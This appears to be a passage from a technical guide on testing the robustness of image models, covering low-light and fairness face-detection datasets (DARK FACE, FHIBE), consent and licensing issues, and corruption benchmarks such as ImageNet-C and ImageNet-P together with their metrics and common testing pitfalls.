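DARK FACE consists of photographs taken in real low light. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (*Advancing Image Understanding in Poor Visibility Environments*, 2019) took them on busy streets around Beijing for a competition. They labelled 10,000 images, each containing between 1 and 34 faces, and set aside 4,000 of them for testing. They first discarded pictures that were too dark to make anything out, so the collection doesn't cover the darkest scenes a night camera will record.

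Results for the detector DSFD give a rough idea of how much the choice of images matters. In 2018 its developers reported an AP of 96.6% on the easy tier of WIDER FACE's validation set, 95.7% on the medium and 90.4% on the hard. Yang, Yuan and colleagues ran DSFD and three other detectors, all trained on WIDER FACE, on DARK FACE, and none achieved a satisfactory detection rate. The teams in the competition had 6,000 labelled DARK FACE images to train on, but the winner scored below 65%. Methods have improved since, but *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) still describes locating faces precisely in severe darkness as difficult.

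The small size of the faces, as well as the darkness, helps explain the results on DARK FACE. Most of its faces cover less than 300 square pixels, or about 17 by 17 pixels, and the smallest measures 1 by 2. To measure the effect of darkness alone, a tester should compare DARK FACE faces with WIDER FACE faces of the same height.

Small faces also make the score very sensitive to the IoU threshold. Suppose a predicted box for a 17-pixel face is the right size but sits three pixels too far right and three too low. The IoU is 196 / 382, or 0.51, just above the usual threshold of 0.5 for a match. On a face 170 pixels across, the same error gives an IoU of 0.93. When *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* raised the threshold to 0.7 on DARK FACE, the AP of every method it tested fell substantially.

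A DARK FACE score is also hard to use without knowing which images were tested and how they were processed. The competition used 6,000 images for training and validation and 4,000 for testing, whereas *FRBNet* (2025) lists 3,600 for training and 1,200 for testing. Many papers brighten the images before running the detector, which changes the result too. Yang, Yuan and colleagues tried seven brightening methods, and most combinations of method and detector improved precision, though results stayed well below those on normally lit photographs. *Self-DACE++* (2026) found that aggressive noise removal can hurt detection by smoothing away fine detail.

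A score on WIDER FACE can mislead if its difficulty tier isn't given. *InfantFace* reports an AP of 0.98 to 1.00 on WIDER FACE for three general-purpose detectors, including DSFD. DSFD's developers reported 90.4% on the hard tier, so *InfantFace* probably used a selection of the easier photographs. The three detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.85 on pictures of newborns.

UFDD is a smaller collection for bad weather and blur, with 6,425 images and 10,897 faces. According to Yang, Yuan and colleagues, it covers weather effects, motion blur and poor focus, and 612 of its images are in low light.

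### Collections borrowed from other tasks

WIDER FACE originally came with no information about the age, gender or skin tone of the people in it, so testers could not use it to check whether a detector misses some groups more often than others. This seems to be the main reason for borrowing collections that do have such labels. Dooley and colleagues, for example, used four of them to audit six face detection systems: Adience, UTKFace, Casual Conversations and Open Images MIAP. (Researchers have since added labels to WIDER FACE itself, and *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) presents an annotated version for fairness tests.)

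Adience and UTKFace are collections for estimating age and gender. Adience has about 26,000 photographs from Flickr albums, sorted into eight age groups. UTKFace has more than 20,000 faces of people aged from 0 to 116, with labels for age, gender and ethnicity. Both come in versions already cropped around one face, which suits age estimation but removes most of the difficulty of detection. A program that ignored the picture and always returned a large box in the middle would do quite well on them. (Faces94, which Hosseini and colleagues used, has the same weakness.)

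Testing on images with one face each also reveals little about how a detector performs on crowds. *Face Density as a Proxy for Data Complexity* (2026) used three off-the-shelf detectors to count faces in photographs from WIDER FACE and Open Images, and the counts became less accurate as the true number of faces rose. To check whether a lack of crowded training images was to blame, the researchers trained a separate counting model on a balanced set of photographs with 1 to 18 faces. At 18 faces, it still undercounted by more than four on average in both collections. Crowded photographs tend to have smaller faces, so the number of faces may not be the underlying cause. Either way, a score from single portraits would overstate how well a detector works in a crowded station.

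Casual Conversations is attractive on ethical grounds because its videos show paid participants who agreed to take part. Its first version has 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities, and its second has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Participants stated their own age and gender, and annotators judged their skin tone. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that the second version shows people facing the camera, largely indoors, with only their head and shoulders visible. Taking ten frames from each video instead of one adds images but no people, so it does little to reduce the margin of error.

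The second version of Casual Conversations also has no boxes around faces. A tester can draw the boxes by hand, or treat the detector's output on the clean image as correct and check whether it changes when the image is perturbed. The second option takes little work, but it measures only stability and leaves out any face that the detector misses on the clean image.

Open Images MIAP adds labels for apparent age and gender to 100,000 photographs of whole scenes, with people at various distances and positions. But its boxes surround whole people, including those with their backs to the camera. When a detector finds no face in a box, a tester has to look at the image to learn whether the detector missed a face or none was visible. About 79% of the images come from Europe and North America and under 2% from Africa.

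### FHIBE

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI published in November 2025, avoids several of these problems. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and areas, and everyone shown agreed to the use of their images. Its face boxes follow the WIDER FACE rules. When Sony's own specialists redrew the boxes on 500 images, the average IoU with the originals was 0.98.

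FHIBE provides unusually detailed information about how each picture was taken. The photographs come from 785 camera models, and the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists recorded camera settings including shutter speed, aperture, light sensitivity and focal length. Participants reported the weather, the type of scene, and whether the camera was above, below or level with their eyes. They also reported the direction of the light but not its brightness, so anyone looking for dim scenes would have to infer them from the camera settings and the approximate time of day. Participants gave their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone, whereas most collections rely on annotators' guesses.

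These records help a tester find out why a detector fails, as well as how often. Xiang and colleagues found that face detectors did slightly better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he". For RetinaFace, a widely used detector, the absence of visible hair was one significant factor. Men without visible hair were often bald, which made their faces harder to detect, while women without visible hair usually wore close-fitting headwear, which left the outline of the face clear.

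The rules for submitting photographs limit what FHIBE can show about robustness. Sony required cameras of at least 8 megapixels and rejected fisheye lenses, digital zoom, filters and most blurred images. Each picture shows one or two participants, who tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Sony used an image generator to paint over any bystanders, and a check on several tasks, including face detection, found that this had no significant effect on performance. FHIBE is therefore a good source of clean images, but results on it are a poor guide to how well a detector will work on crowds or footage from wide-angle security cameras.

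Its coverage of people is uneven too. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania, but only 4% from Europe. It includes no children. Participants had to pass an English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of the US states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Dividing the images by age group, pronoun, detailed ancestry and skin tone together produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images, which is far too few for a reliable error rate in most of them.

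### FHIBE's face detection results by group

The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) gives results for two detectors, MTCNN and RetinaFace. The score is average recall, which is the share of faces found, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The table shows some of the groups. Skin types run from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

| Group | Images | MTCNN | RetinaFace |
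|---|---|---|---|
| She/her/hers | 5,037 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| He/him/his | 5,825 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Skin type VI | 3,151 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Skin type II | 1,398 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Skin type I | 533 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Aged 18–29 | 6,057 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Aged 60 and over | 484 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| African ancestry | 5,249 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Asian ancestry | 4,362 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| European ancestry | 929 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

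MTCNN scored nine points lower on the darkest skin than on skin type II, and seven points lower on people of African ancestry than on people of Asian ancestry. RetinaFace showed almost no difference in either case. Both detectors scored lower on people over 60, but the 484 images of that group probably show only 80 or so people, at about six photographs each. Both detectors are several years old and their results differ on skin tone, so they are weak evidence about any other product, and a buyer would need to test the product itself.

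Average recall falls both when a detector misses faces and when it places boxes loosely, so a score of 0.64 does not mean that the detector missed 36% of the faces. A detector that found every face with an IoU of 0.77 would pass the six thresholds from 0.50 to 0.75, fail the other four, and score 0.60. Average recall also doesn't count false detections.

This matters for the largest gaps in the supplement, which come from combining attributes. Sony's researchers measured the gap between two groups as

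D = 1 − (median score of the worst group / median score of the best group),

using only groups with at least ten people and differences that were statistically significant. For MTCNN the largest gap was 0.38, between men over 60 with skin type V and men aged 18 to 29 with type I. For RetinaFace it was 0.33, between men of African ancestry with type II skin and women of Asian ancestry with type I.

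These numbers are coarse. An image with one face can only score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, depending on how many thresholds the box passes, so the medians move in steps as well. Most of MTCNN's gaps are 0.12, 0.25 or 0.38, which fits a median of 0.8 in the best group and 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5 in the worst. If that reading is right, the typical face in MTCNN's worst group passed five thresholds, up to an IoU of 0.70, and would count as found at the usual threshold of 0.5. The gap would then mostly reflect how precisely the detector draws the box, which matters if another program uses the crop but much less if the operator only wants to count people. Recall by group at a threshold of 0.5 would settle the question, but the supplement doesn't give it.

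Differences between the photographs may also explain part of the gaps. One of RetinaFace's largest gaps, 0.25, was between faces of different sizes. It did worst on faces at least 1,500 pixels high and best on those between 50 and 299 pixels. This may be because RetinaFace was trained on WIDER FACE, where only 7% of faces are over 300 pixels high. If one demographic group had submitted more close-up portraits than another, that alone could have produced a gap between them. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is observational and can't attribute every difference to a cause.

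The supplement also has results for the same two detectors on WIDER FACE and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. RetinaFace scored 0.44 for women and 0.43 for men on COCO, 0.74 and 0.69 on WIDER FACE, and 0.81 and 0.79 on FHIBE. Its scores differed by more than 0.35 between COCO and FHIBE, but by at most 0.05 between women and men in the same collection. The WIDER FACE figures exclude faces whose gender, age or skin tone annotators could not judge, which probably removes many of the smallest faces and makes the scores higher than they would be on the full set.

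### Consent, licences and withdrawn collections

Testers may not be allowed to use the images that best suit a test. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 collections of images of people that researchers have used in fairness tests. Only four mention consent from the people shown, and the makers of seven well-known ones have withdrawn them, usually without saying why. Copies of withdrawn collections often still circulate inside other collections. IJB-A, which Yang and colleagues listed in 2015 among the standard sets for face detection, is no longer available, so nobody can properly compare a new detector with the old results on it.

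A Creative Commons licence gives permission from the copyright holder, usually the photographer, but not from the people in the picture. Xiang and colleagues note that many makers of collections wrongly assume it also deals with those people's privacy. The makers of WIDER FACE took their images from search engines and describe no step in which they asked anyone's permission. This rules out WIDER FACE, like ImageNet, for an organisation that needs everyone's consent.

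The DARK FACE licence forbids commercial use and sharing altered copies of the images. A company testing its own product would need separate permission, and a researcher who adds noise to the images could publish the scores but not the noisy images.

FHIBE's terms are stricter in some ways. Companies may use it, but Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* describes it as strictly for work on fairness and bias. Users may train models on it only to build tools that reduce bias. This restriction protects the people in the photographs and, if developers obey it, keeps the test images out of other training data. Hutiri and Hoag add that users may not evaluate tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition or detection of suspicious behaviour, which rules out some of the systems that most need testing. They also say users may not create derivative works of the images. Adding simulated fog to a photograph might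 count as one, so a tester planning a corruption test on FHIBE should ask Sony first.

Participants in FHIBE can withdraw their consent at any time. Sony then removes their images, replaces them with similar ones where possible, and tells users to delete the old version. Two FHIBE scores measured a year apart may therefore come from slightly different images. Testers should record which version they used, and should compare two detectors by running both on the same version.

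Consent is also difficult to verify. Sony removed 3,848 photographs because it saw signs that the people shown might not have submitted them. It then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining participants, chosen at random, and found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) online. It excluded those 14 but did not search for the others in the same way, so a similar share of them may never have agreed to take part.

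Sony spent about $308,500 on collecting images and about $450,000 more on checking, legal work and the data platform. That comes to roughly $74 for each published photograph, not counting the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project.

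## Applying artificial perturbations and scoring the labels

A tester can use software to alter clean photographs with known labels, then count the model's errors. The best-known collection made this way is ImageNet-C, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each corruption comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions and the full set has 3.75 million images.

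### The 15 corruptions and the rule against training on them

The corruptions belong to four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or shrinks small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

People cope well with kinds of image damage they have never seen before, such as a new Instagram filter, and the benchmark is meant to test whether classifiers can do the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. They allow training on other photographs, as well as cropping, mirroring and distortions outside the set, such as uniform noise. The rule matters because a model trained on one kind of damage often improves only on that kind. Earlier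 studies that they cite found that training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types.

ImageNet-C provides four extra corruptions for tuning models, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. A developer who tries 20 versions of a model on the main test corruptions and publishes the best score breaks the spirit of the rule against training on them, even if no corrupted image entered the training data.

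A buyer usually has no way to check whether a vendor followed the rule. Models trained on billions of web images have also been trained, without anyone intending it, on plenty of images with fog, blur and heavy compression. LAION-C, a newer benchmark, therefore uses distortions chosen to be rare on the web.

### How software produces noise, blur, fog and pixelation

To add Gaussian noise, a program changes each colour value v in the image to

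v′ = v + σz,

where z is a fresh random draw from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the strength. It then cuts off anything below 0 or above 255. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how strongly each ImageNet-C severity alters a set of everyday photographs. Their figures imply that Gaussian noise typically moves a colour value by about 19 at severity 1 and about 75 at severity 5.

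For defocus blur, the program replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels in a disc around it, using a larger disc for higher severity. A point of light becomes a small bright disc, much as it does through a badly focused lens. The program uses the same size of disc across the whole picture, whereas a real lens keeps objects at one distance sharp.

To add fog, the program generates a random cloud pattern for each image with the diamond-square algorithm. The algorithm puts random values at the four corners of a square, then sets the centre to the average of the corners plus a random amount. It fills in the middle of each side in a similar way, then repeats the process on smaller and smaller squares, using smaller random amounts each time. The program then blends the cloud into the photograph.

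Pixelation is the simplest of the four perturbations. The program shrinks the image and then enlarges it to its original size, so each remaining pixel becomes a visible block.

### Corruption error and mCE

The corruptions differ a great deal in difficulty. AlexNet, which Hendrycks and Dietterich use as their fixed reference, mislabels 56.5% of images on average when the corruption is brightness and 92.3% when it is impulse noise. To put the corruptions on a common scale, they divide each model's errors by AlexNet's. If E(f, s, c) is the share of images that classifier f mislabels under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error (CE) is

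CE(f, c) = 100 × [ sum over s = 1 to 5 of E(f, s, c) ] / [ sum over s = 1 to 5 of E(AlexNet, s, c) ].

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the plain average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7. Its corruption errors range from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass blur, with 77 for pixelation. AlexNet mislabels 71.8% of pixelated images, so ResNet-50 must mislabel about 55% of them (0.77 × 71.8%).

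ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 measures its error relative to AlexNet's, not the percentage of images it gets wrong. Without the division by AlexNet's error, the average error across all 15 corruptions is about 61% for ResNet-50 and 79% for AlexNet. An operator will usually find these plain error rates more useful. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference model would do, including an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is the average error.

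Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives more weight to each mistake on the corruptions where AlexNet made fewer errors, because the average weights the 15 ratios equally. Cutting the error on brightness by one percentage point lowers the corruption error for brightness by 1.8 points, while the same cut on impulse noise lowers its corruption error by only 1.1.

### Relative mCE

A model can have a good mCE just because it was more accurate to begin with. Relative corruption error looks only at the accuracy a model loses:

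Relative CE(f, c) = 100 × [ sum over s of ( E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean) ) ] / [ sum over s of ( E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean) ) ].

AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean images to 71.8% on pixelated ones, an increase of 28.3 points. ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to about 55.3%, an increase of about 31.4 points. ResNet-50's relative corruption error for pixelation is the ratio of these increases, 100 × 31.4 / 28.3, or about 111. Its average across all 15 corruptions, the relative mCE, is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100.

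Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness in itself barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that the better mCE mostly reflects better accuracy on clean images. This is a reasonable interpretation of the relative score, but ResNet-50 labels about 39% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 21% for AlexNet. Someone choosing between the two for real use would therefore have no reason to prefer AlexNet.

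A more basic problem with using relative mCE alone is that a useless classifier can get a perfect score. A classifier that answers "teapot" to every picture is wrong 99.9% of the time with or without noise, so its error doesn't rise and its relative mCE is 0. The measure is also unstable where AlexNet's error rises only slightly. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points, and SqueezeNet, a small network with similar clean accuracy, has a relative corruption error of 229 there. It makes sense to report relative mCE next to the clean error, and not to rank models by it.

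### What the average hides

Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for five older networks show how much the ranking depends on the measure. All the figures except clean error are relative to AlexNet, and lower is better for every measure. The flip rate, from the companion benchmark ImageNet-P, measures how often labels change between nearly identical images.

| Model | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | CE for pixelation | Mean flip rate |
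|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 102 | 66.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 85 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 80 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 77 | 58.0 |

VGG-19 with batch normalisation (a step that rescales the values inside the network) scores better overall than ResNet-18, with an mCE of 81.6 against 84.7 (lower is better). But it scores worse on pixelated images, with 85 against 80. It mislabels about 61% of them, compared with about 57% for ResNet-18. ResNet-18 is therefore the better choice of the two for a service that receives mostly low-resolution pictures.

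VGG-19 with batch normalisation is 4.4 points better than the other model on clean images and about 3.6 points worse on pixelated ones. The other model is therefore better overall only when pixelated images make up more than 4.4 / (4.4 + 3.6), or roughly 55%, of the total. This assumes that the five severities occur equally often. If the pictures are only slightly pixelated, the tester needs the results for severities 1 and 2, which the summary figures don't include.

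The choice of corruptions is another source of bias. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* points out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no occlusions, shifts or rotations. Noise and blur therefore account for seven of the 15 terms in the mCE. An operator mainly worried about boxes blocking the view of a shelf would learn almost nothing from the mCE.

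Weighting the corruptions based on the operator's own images would help, and even rough weights would probably be better than equal ones. Another option is to score the worst case. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a pair of benchmarks for outlining and locating objects, takes the lowest score over all corruptions at a given severity. This keeps 14 good results from hiding one very bad one, but the worst corruption, which is impulse noise for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, may never occur in practice.

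One advantage of testing on a broad set of corruptions is that it exposes fixes that help with some corruptions but do harm elsewhere. Hosseini and colleagues reported results for their noise filter only on noisy images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a filter that estimated the noise in each image in front of ResNet-50, the mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the filter removed fine detail from images without noise, which outweighed the gain on noisy ones. Evening out the local contrast of each image lowered the mCE to 74.5, though this network also had some extra training on images treated in the same way.

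### ImageNet-P and flip probability

ImageNet-P tests whether a system's label stays the same when the picture barely changes. A camera watching a still object produces a stream of nearly identical pictures, and people lose trust in a system whose answer keeps changing. For each validation image, ImageNet-P has short sequences of more than 30 frames, in which one of ten perturbations changes the picture a little at a time. In one kind of sequence, the image slides sideways by one pixel per frame. Others rotate, tilt, enlarge or brighten the image, or add snow.

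The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the top label changes. With m sequences of n frames each, where x(i, j) is frame j of sequence i,

FP(f) = [ number of pairs (i, j), j ≥ 2, with f(x(i, j)) ≠ f(x(i, j − 1)) ] / [ m(n − 1) ].

The frames in a noise sequence have no natural order, so the tester instead compares each one with the clean first frame. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations.

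When a picture gradually changes scale, ResNet-18 changes its top label at 15.6% of the steps. That is between four and five changes over a sequence of 31 frames, though a person would describe the picture the same way throughout. One might expect fewer changes given the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Models that are more accurate on corrupted images also don't always have steadier labels. VGG-19 has a higher mean corruption error (mCE) than ResNet-18 but a lower flip rate.

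Many labelling services return several labels, and a user may care about more than the first. Hendrycks and Dietterich define a distance between two lists of five labels that grows as labels change places or drop out. Swapping the top two labels gives a distance of 2, and replacing the fifth label with the one ranked sixth gives a distance of 1.

Flip probability doesn't depend on the true label, so a change from a wrong answer to the right one counts against the model as much as a change from right to wrong. It is a sensible measure for a live display, but it can't replace an error rate.

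### Requiring the right answer every time

A stricter score counts a success only when the model is right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 18 large language models, using 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Some are about text and others about pictures, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them.

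The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants of a question, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop still matters to anyone who planned to rely on the single-try figure in an unattended process.

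Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong. The exam therefore over-represents known weaknesses, as ImageNet-A does, and its scores don't show how often these models fail on easy questions in general.

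The same rule is easy to apply to altered photographs. Suppose a tester makes five batches of noisy copies, each containing one copy of the same 1,000 photographs, and a model labels 90% of each batch correctly. It might fail on the same 100 photographs every time, or on a different 100 in each batch. In the first case 90% of the photographs are always labelled correctly, and in the second only 50% are. The first model has a fixed set of objects it cannot label, which an operator can look for, while the second fails unpredictably. A tester who saves the individual answers can tell the two apart without running more tests.

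### Corruptions that depend on distance

ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat surface. Its fog is no thicker over a distant hill than over a nearby dog, and its motion blur smears both equally. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, present 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance of each part of the scene from the camera. For fog they use the standard optical formula,

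I(x) = R(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β d(x)),

where R is the clean image at pixel x, I is the foggy one, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and β is the thickness. With β at 0.05 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 61% of its own light, and one 50 metres away keeps 8%.

Ordinary photographs don't record distances, so the researchers used a second model to estimate them for ImageNet. On scenes with known distances, a model's errors under corruptions built from the estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors under corruptions built from the true values. This correlation is high enough to make the method practical, though an estimate that misplaces the background will also misplace the fog. Other corruptions in the set, including new light sources, changes of viewpoint and objects that block each other, need a full three-dimensional model of the scene,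 which distance estimates from a single photograph can't provide.

To test realism, Kar and colleagues made 200 images with artificially shallow focus and compared them with versions made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program. One model's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, and ImageNet-C's defocus blur matched the Adobe versions less well. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because Adobe's images are also simulations and the model estimated the orientation of surfaces rather than labelling images.

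The labelling results give a better reason to run both benchmarks. Kar and colleagues applied their corruptions to ImageNet's validation images and tested classifiers from the published robustness rankings. The classifiers ranked in a similar order, but some differences between them vanished. ANT, a training method that uses specially chosen noise, had a better mCE than the rival method AugMix on ImageNet-C but about the same on the new set. Part of its advantage seems to have been specific to ImageNet-C's corruptions.

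### Damage to the raw sensor data

A camera reduces noise, corrects colours and adjusts brightness as it turns the sensor's readings into a finished picture, which it usually compresses. Noise that a tester adds to the finished picture skips these steps. For RAW-Bench, *RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) applies 17 corruptions to the sensor's raw readings instead.

Low light shows why this makes a difference. If x is a raw reading in normal light and l is the share of light that remains, the darkened reading is

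y = l x + n,

where n is random noise with variance δr² + δs l x. The constant part, δr², comes from the electronics, and the other part comes from the light itself and grows with it. For RAW-Bench, l is a random value between 0.05 and 0.4. If the light drops to a tenth and the electronic noise is negligible, the signal falls by a factor of 10 but the typical size of the noise falls only by √10, or 3.2. The noise is then about three times as large relative to the picture, and brightening the picture afterwards brings it out. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise has the same strength in a bright sky as in a dark doorway.

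RAW-Bench also includes faults that tests on finished pictures rarely cover, such as lens flare, dark corners, coloured fringes, dead rows of pixels and the colour response of another maker's sensor. Its rain and snow effects are less of an advance because they come from a general-purpose image toolbox.

So far the benchmark covers locating and outlining objects, not labelling. In one set of results, a detector working from raw images scored a mean average precision of 87.7% in normal conditions, 86.2% with sensor noise, 80.3% in low light and 64.3% with both low light and flare. Cui and colleagues describe the training as in-domain, which appears to mean that the detector was trained on images with the same corruption. If so, a detector trained without those corruptions would do worse, and the figures aren't comparable with results under ImageNet-C's rule.

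The practical obstacle is a shortage of raw image files. The detection test uses 4,259 photographs of three kinds of object, all taken with one Nikon camera, and ImageNet has no raw files. The approach suits a company that designs its own camera and can pass the damaged readings through its own processing. It is less useful to a company that sends finished JPEGs to someone else's labelling service, unless that company also controls the camera.

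### Gradual changes from an image generator

Heavy snow covers objects and changes how they look, and no simple formula can reproduce these effects convincingly. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of 100 ImageNet categories under 14 gradual changes. Six are kinds of weather or haze, such as snow, fog and sandstorms, and eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo.

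For each category and each change they trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's internal numbers. If θ stands for the original numbers and Δ for the adjustments, the generator runs with

θ* = θ + sΔ,

and raising s from zero turns a clear scene into a snowy one by degrees. The adjustments switch on only after the first quarter of the generation process, which has by then settled the layout, so the object stays roughly where it was. The published set has 192,168 images, and the researchers ran more than 40 classifiers on it.

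At high settings, an image generator sometimes produces a picture without the intended object, so a classifier that fails to find the object has made no mistake. ImageNet-C mostly avoids this problem. Dünkel and colleagues labelled a sample of generated images by hand and used it to test automatic filters. A common filter, which compares the picture with a text description of the category, removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. The good images it removed tended to be difficult, which inflated accuracy on the rest. Their own combination of four checks removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones. In a user study, about 1% of the images in the final set did not show their category.

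Because the change is gradual, we can find a failure point for each picture, the smallest s at which the classifier is wrong. The noise density at which Cloud Vision's labels became wrong was a similar measurement. Failures build up slowly as s increases for snow, but most failures for cartoon style occur around s = 1.5, possibly because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet category and the classifiers switch to that label. In painting style, ViT, a standard vision transformer, did better than the other network designs under small changes and worse under large ones. An average over all strengths would hide this difference, and Dünkel and colleagues recommend publishing accuracy at each strength.

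The main doubt is whether the generator adds only snow. It learned from web pictures in which snow appears with things such as mountains, winter clothes or dim light, and it may add some of these too, which makes it hard to attribute a drop in accuracy to snow alone. Generated images also differ from photographs before anyone adds snow. ResNet-50 labelled 68% of ordinary Stable Diffusion images correctly, and 74% after the researchers tuned the generator to imitate ImageNet. A tester should therefore measure every drop from the accuracy on clean generated images, not on real photographs.

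### Sorting degradations by cause and measuring their strength

The same name can refer to different kinds of image damage. A picture may be blurred because the lens was out of focus, the camera moved, or noise-reduction software smoothed it too much. Becker and colleagues classify each degradation by its cause and its visible effect. The causes follow the stages an image passes through: the environment, the sensor and lens, the processing software, and the transfer of the data. There are 11 kinds of effect, including noise, blur and obstruction, and combining causes with effects gives 12 main groups.

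The four causes are mostly useful to a tester as a checklist. An operator can note what could go wrong at each stage of the actual system and see which of those faults the chosen benchmark leaves out. ImageNet-C, for instance, has nothing like a picture missing a strip after a transmission fault. Some degradations have more than one cause, and Becker and colleagues present their assignment of these as a convention.

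Their measurements of severity are probably more immediately useful. One of their three measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 20 × log₁₀(255 / r) decibels, where r is the typical difference between a colour value in the clean image and in the altered one. A lower PSNR means a stronger alteration. The averages for some ImageNet-C corruptions are as follows.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
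|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Frosted glass blur | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

JPEG compression at severity 5 changes pixel values less than Gaussian noise does at severity 1. Elastic transformation changes them most at severity 2, and the change then drops sharply at higher severities. The other two measures, which are closer to what people notice, show the same drop. A graph of accuracy against severity for elastic transformation may therefore have a bump caused by the uneven severity scale rather than by the model.

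PSNR does not predict how hard an image is to label, and Becker and colleagues don't claim that it does. Brightness changes pixel values more than Gaussian noise does at every severity in the table, yet AlexNet makes fewer errors on it than on any of the other 14 corruptions. The measurements are useful for checking that two tests applied the same corruption at the same strength, because "Gaussian blur" at level 3 can be much stronger in one software package than in another.

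### Common errors in running the test

Resizing an image after corrupting it is perhaps the easiest way to get a misleadingly good score. Many ImageNet classifiers take pictures 224 pixels square. Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise of severity 3 to a picture 896 pixels square, which changes a typical colour value by about 41. The software then shrinks the picture by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Averaging 16 independent errors divides their typical size by 4, so only about 10 remains, roughly half the noise of severity 1. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply separate editions of their benchmark for different input sizes, and a tester who wants comparable scores should use the edition that matches the classifier. In a deployed system, the noise arises before the resizing, so a test of that system should keep the same order and state the noise level at full size.

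JPEG compression can affect the test images more than once. ImageNet-C's files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. If the tester crops the files and saves them as JPEGs again, or an upload tool does this without the tester noticing, the damage increases and some of the fine noise disappears. Testers should give the published files to the model unchanged and save any corrupted images they make themselves in a lossless format such as PNG. Putting the clean images through the same steps also helps, because the corruption is then the only difference between the two sets.

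Some images are too badly damaged for anyone to label. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", and a model's failure on images that people can't label either is little evidence of a weakness in the model. A tester can show a few hundred of the worst images to people who haven't seen the originals, and leave out any severity at which they often get the label wrong. The tester should also report results for each severity separately, since a camera that produces only mild blur won't produce images as damaged as those at severity 5.

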